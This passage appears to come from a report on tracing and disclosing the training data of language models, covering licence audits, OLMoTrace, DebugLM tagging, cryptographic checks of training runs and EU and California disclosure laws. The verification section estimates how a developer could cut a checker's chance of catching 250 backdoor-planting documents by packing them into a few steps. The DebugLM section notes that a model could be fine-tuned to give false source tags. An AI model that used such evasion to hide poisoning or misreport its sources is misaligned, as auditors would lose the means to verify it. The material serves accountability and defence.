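Smaller developers often publish even less. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. It found a training dataset listed in the standard field for 7.1% of them, and the starting model listed for 29.6%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of this fall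 is probably due to people shifting from small models that classify text to large ones that generate it.

### Missing and mistaken licences

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions, such as why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who maintains it.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has tried to reconstruct this information for datasets that lack it. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. The researchers looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the listings on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. These sites listed no licence for 69–72% of the datasets. Searching papers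 and repositories by hand reduced that share to 31%.

The listings were too permissive for 16% to 29% of the datasets, depending on the site. These figures include restricted datasets for which a site listed no licence, but incorrect listings were also common. Creators had limited 432 of the datasets to non-commercial or academic use, and Hugging Face listed 122 of those as open to commercial use. Contributors often seem to have mistaken the licence on a repository's code for a licence on its data.

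Repackaging makes this worse, because people combine datasets into collections, then combine the collections, and cite only the most recent package. The volunteers had to search about 500 papers to find where the text originally came from. Mahari and colleagues also built software that produces a short, searchable record for each dataset, so that a developer who merges two collections can merge their records too. A datasheet is an essay about one dataset, so a developer who trains on hundreds of datasets would have to read and summarise hundreds of datasheets.

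*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the Initiative, audited 3,916 datasets and the sources behind them. Measured in tokens, 79% of the text was in datasets that had a permissive licence or none but drew on at least one source that prohibited commercial use. Often that source was a commercial language model whose terms forbid customers to use its output to build competitors. Whether such terms bind someone who only downloads the dataset is an open legal question.

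Permissions also change over time. Websites use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages) what they may visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply three common pretraining corpora. In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's text came from sites that completely barred at least one crawler used for AI or web archiving. By April 2024 the figure was 5–7%, and for the largest sites it was 20–33%. One of the corpora, C4, consists of pages collected in April 2019, before almost all of these restrictions were introduced. A record that gives only the name of the corpus therefore doesn't show whether a site objected when its pages were collected, or whether it objects now.

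### Searching the training data for a model's words

When a developer does publish the training data, people can search it for the phrases a model produces. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute, does this within seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches all the training data of one of the institute's models, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

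1. The software finds every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching stretch.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest products and rank first.
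3. It fetches up to ten passages that contain each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole conversation.

Reading the whole corpus for every response would make the first step far too slow, so the developers sort the corpus in advance, listing the text from every position onwards in alphabetical order. Suppose the response contains "the cat sat quietly" and the corpus doesn't. The software looks up where this phrase would go in the sorted list and finds it would fall between "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat slept". The longest match must be with one of these neighbours, so a single lookup shows that "the cat sat" appears in the corpus and "the cat sat quietly" doesn't.

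In one example, the model generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words. A reader could then open the pages and judge whether to trust them. In another, the model solved a competition problem that required calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten. The same calculation, with the answer 210, appeared in the post-training data.

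These matches show that the text was in the training data, provided the developer has indexed the data it trained the model on. They don't show that the text caused the response. The model might have calculated 210 without that example, and its training data probably describes the Space Needle in many other wordings. The tool's developers warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the output, or even as evidence supporting it. Establishing a cause requires the retraining or gradient-based estimates described earlier.

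A failed search doesn't show that a source was absent, either. A model that writes "sum = cost * n" may have copied the line "total = price * count" and renamed the variables, leaving no long stretch of matching text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did better than a rival method on fragments of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results.

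### Training a model to name its sources

DebugLM, which Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DEBUGLM*, builds the record into the model. The developer gives each dataset a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model then trains on two versions of every example. The first version is the ordinary prompt and response. In the second, a debugging marker comes before the prompt and the dataset's tag comes after the response. The total loss is

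L = L_standard + β L_debug

where the two terms are the losses on the two versions and β (beta) sets how much the second one counts. In normal use the model answers as usual. When a developer adds the marker to a prompt, the model answers and then names a dataset.

Mo and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights each on five datasets, using supervised fine-tuning for four and reinforcement learning for one. The datasets covered invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous science. Given new questions from the same datasets, the models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. Accuracy was lowest on TruthfulQA, the misconceptions dataset, at 85% for one model and 90% for the other. The researchers also trained the models to refuse questions related to a dataset when the prompt contained that dataset's tag, and this worked almost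 perfectly.

The high accuracy doesn't establish that the models can trace what they learned to its source. A separate classifier with only 1 billion weights did slightly better, at about 98%, even though it had no access to the models' weights. It had learned to recognise what text from each dataset looks like, and the tagged models may be doing much the same. When the researchers converted questions to multiple choice, so that the answer was a single letter, the accuracy of the external methods fell sharply, but DebugLM's didn't. However, DebugLM could still use the question, and the subject of a question is often enough to identify the dataset.

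Before any tagged training, the Qwen model already answered 77% of the hazardous science questions correctly, so it must have learned most of this material in pretraining. After the tagged training, it answered 78% correctly and attributed every answer to the tagged dataset. These attributions correctly identify which dataset the questions resemble, but most are wrong about where the knowledge came from.

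In another test, each question needed facts from two tagged sources. The researchers sampled ten answers and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. The models succeeded more than 99% of the time, but this scoring doesn't penalize also naming wrong sources. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources, and that it can't be added to a finished model without further training. They also warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags. Because the model itself generates the tags, an outsider who distrusts the developer has no more reason to trust them.

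### Proving that given data produced given weights

An outsider who wants proof can check the training itself. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud called this a proof of training data, meaning a procedure by which a developer convinces a checker that particular data produced particular weights. The basic procedure is:

1. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training and hands over hashes of the saved weights, the code, the settings and the data in the order of use. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the contents, but they prevent the developer from changing anything later.
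2. The checker picks some intervals at random.
3. The developer supplies the data for those intervals and the weights at the start and end of each. The checker confirms that they match the hashes, runs the training for those intervals again and compares the results.

In 2023 the comparison had to allow for small differences, because rounding usually makes two runs diverge slightly. A dishonest developer could try to hide changes within that allowance, so the proposal added a second test. A model's loss is usually a little lower on examples it has just trained on, and the checker can measure whether the claimed examples show this effect. The test can reveal that a developer skipped much of the claimed data, but it is poor at detecting a small amount of secret extra data.

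Exact arithmetic removes the need for an allowance. Gensyn's Open-1B lets anyone replay a training step and compare every bit. The formula given earlier for finding a malicious document in a random sample also gives the chance of finding a falsified step. Open-1B had 80,957 steps. Suppose a developer secretly added 250 malicious documents, the number that planted a back door in the poisoning experiments, each in a different step. A checker who replays 1,000 steps, about 1.2% of the run, has a 95% chance of catching at least one of those steps. If the developer packs the documents into ten steps, the chance falls to 12%. This is a reason to share the steps among many checkers, as Gensyn proposes.

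A complete check must start from random weights that the checker can regenerate from the seed. Otherwise, the developer could begin with a model already trained on undisclosed text. With reinforcement learning, the checker must also reproduce the model's own attempts. Even then, the check shows only which data went into the run. If a developer downloaded pirated books and labelled them as licensed, every hash would still match. A malicious web page that the developer collected without noticing would also pass.

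The checker also has to see the data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could in principle remove this requirement, but they take far more computation than the training itself.

A developer who only wants a better internal record can get one with much less computation. Nautiyal's Traceprop, for example, stores the name of the source file with each compressed gradient. This helps the developer's engineers, but outsiders still have to trust the developer.

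### When another model wrote the data

All these records become harder to interpret when a language model wrote the training text. A web page's address and date are a reasonable account of its origin if a person wrote it, but a page written by a model also depends on that model's training data, which may be unrecorded and may include text from older models.

Model-written text is increasingly common in training data. In the datasets that Longpre, Singh and colleagues audited, the amount of model-written text was less than 0.1% of the amount from online encyclopaedias in 2020 and about 10% in 2024. The most common author listed for model-written datasets, at 15% of them, was "ChatGPT, version unspecified". OpenAI has changed the model behind that name many times, so the label doesn't identify which model wrote the text. Even the Allen Institute's records have got worse in this respect. Islam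 and Zaman gave OLMo 2 credit for disclosing which other models it depended on, but OLMo 3 no longer met the requirement.

A developer who doesn't know which model wrote a dataset can't judge the risk of subliminal learning, which is usually strongest between models that share a base model. Models also pass on habits to other models from the same company, as OpenAI found when it searched later fine-tuning data for mentions of goblins.

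A developer can record the model, version, prompt and date for each generated example. This is probably easier than recording the origin of a web page, since software creates the text. But the record doesn't show what the earlier model was trained on, and most companies that sell access to models don't publish their training data. Generated text on web pages is even harder to trace, because people post it without labelling it and crawlers collect it along with text written by people.

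### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty also covers models released under a free licence.

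California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop generative AI systems that they offer to Californians. It covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. In December 2025, xAI sued, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and unconstitutionally compels speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued but did not settle whether it is constitutional.

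| Question | Software repository | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went in? | Every line of every version | Names of large public datasets and the top tenth of scraped web domains | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| How much? | Exact | One of three broad size ranges | Number of data points, as a range if the developer prefers |
| Who wrote each item? | Named author for each change | Not required | Not required |
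| On what terms? | Usually a licence file | Whether the company licensed data from rights holders | Whether the data includes copyrighted, bought or licensed material |
| Did models write any of it? | Only if programmers note it | Yes, with the names of marketed models used | Whether the developer used synthetic data |

The EU's size ranges for text are below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion, so the top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The list of domains is more informative. C4 draws on about 15.9 million domains, so a company that had scraped the same sites would have to name about 1.6 million of them. A newspaper could learn from the list that its site had supplied text, but not which articles the model trained on, how many times it trained on each, or whether a filter had removed most of the site's articles. Neither law gives a researcher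 enough information to retrain a model or trace a fault.

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose more, though mostly to the other side's lawyers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a judge in the New York Times's case against OpenAI ordered the company in January 2026 to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. These show what the models produce but don't list what they were trained on. The origin of data can also decide a case. In June 2025 a US court held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so a developer may need to show how it obtained each copy. In Britain, Getty Images largely lost the chance to pursue its main claim about training because nobody could show that the training had happened there.

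### Why developers withhold more

One reason developers give for not publishing more is competition. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety when it declined to describe how it had built the dataset. If data is the part of a model that competitors can't easily copy, as Karpathy's and Betker's arguments suggest, a model developer has the same motive to hide its data as a software company has to hide its source code.

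Copyright is another reason for secrecy. Mahari and colleagues think that growing legal scrutiny and the work of tracing sources both discourage developers from acknowledging them. A detailed list would make it easier for rights holders to find their work and sue. This explains the secrecy but does little to justify it, since an author whose book is in the corpus has a legitimate interest in knowing.

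Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding the text itself. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could make personal information, copyrighted passages and toxic material in the training data easier to find. But a company can withhold patients' records and still name the hospital they came from.

Security concerns are harder to assess. A list of the exact pages in a corpus would help an attacker choose where to plant malicious documents, particularly if the developer collects from the same sites again. It would also let outside researchers look for documents that attackers have already planted.

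Most of these reasons apply only to public disclosure, so they don't rule out disclosure to a regulator or an auditor under a duty of confidence. A developer could also publish only the hashes of its training data when it releases a model. This would reveal none of the text, but if a dispute arose years later, the developer could show a court the data and prove that it hadn't changed since the release.
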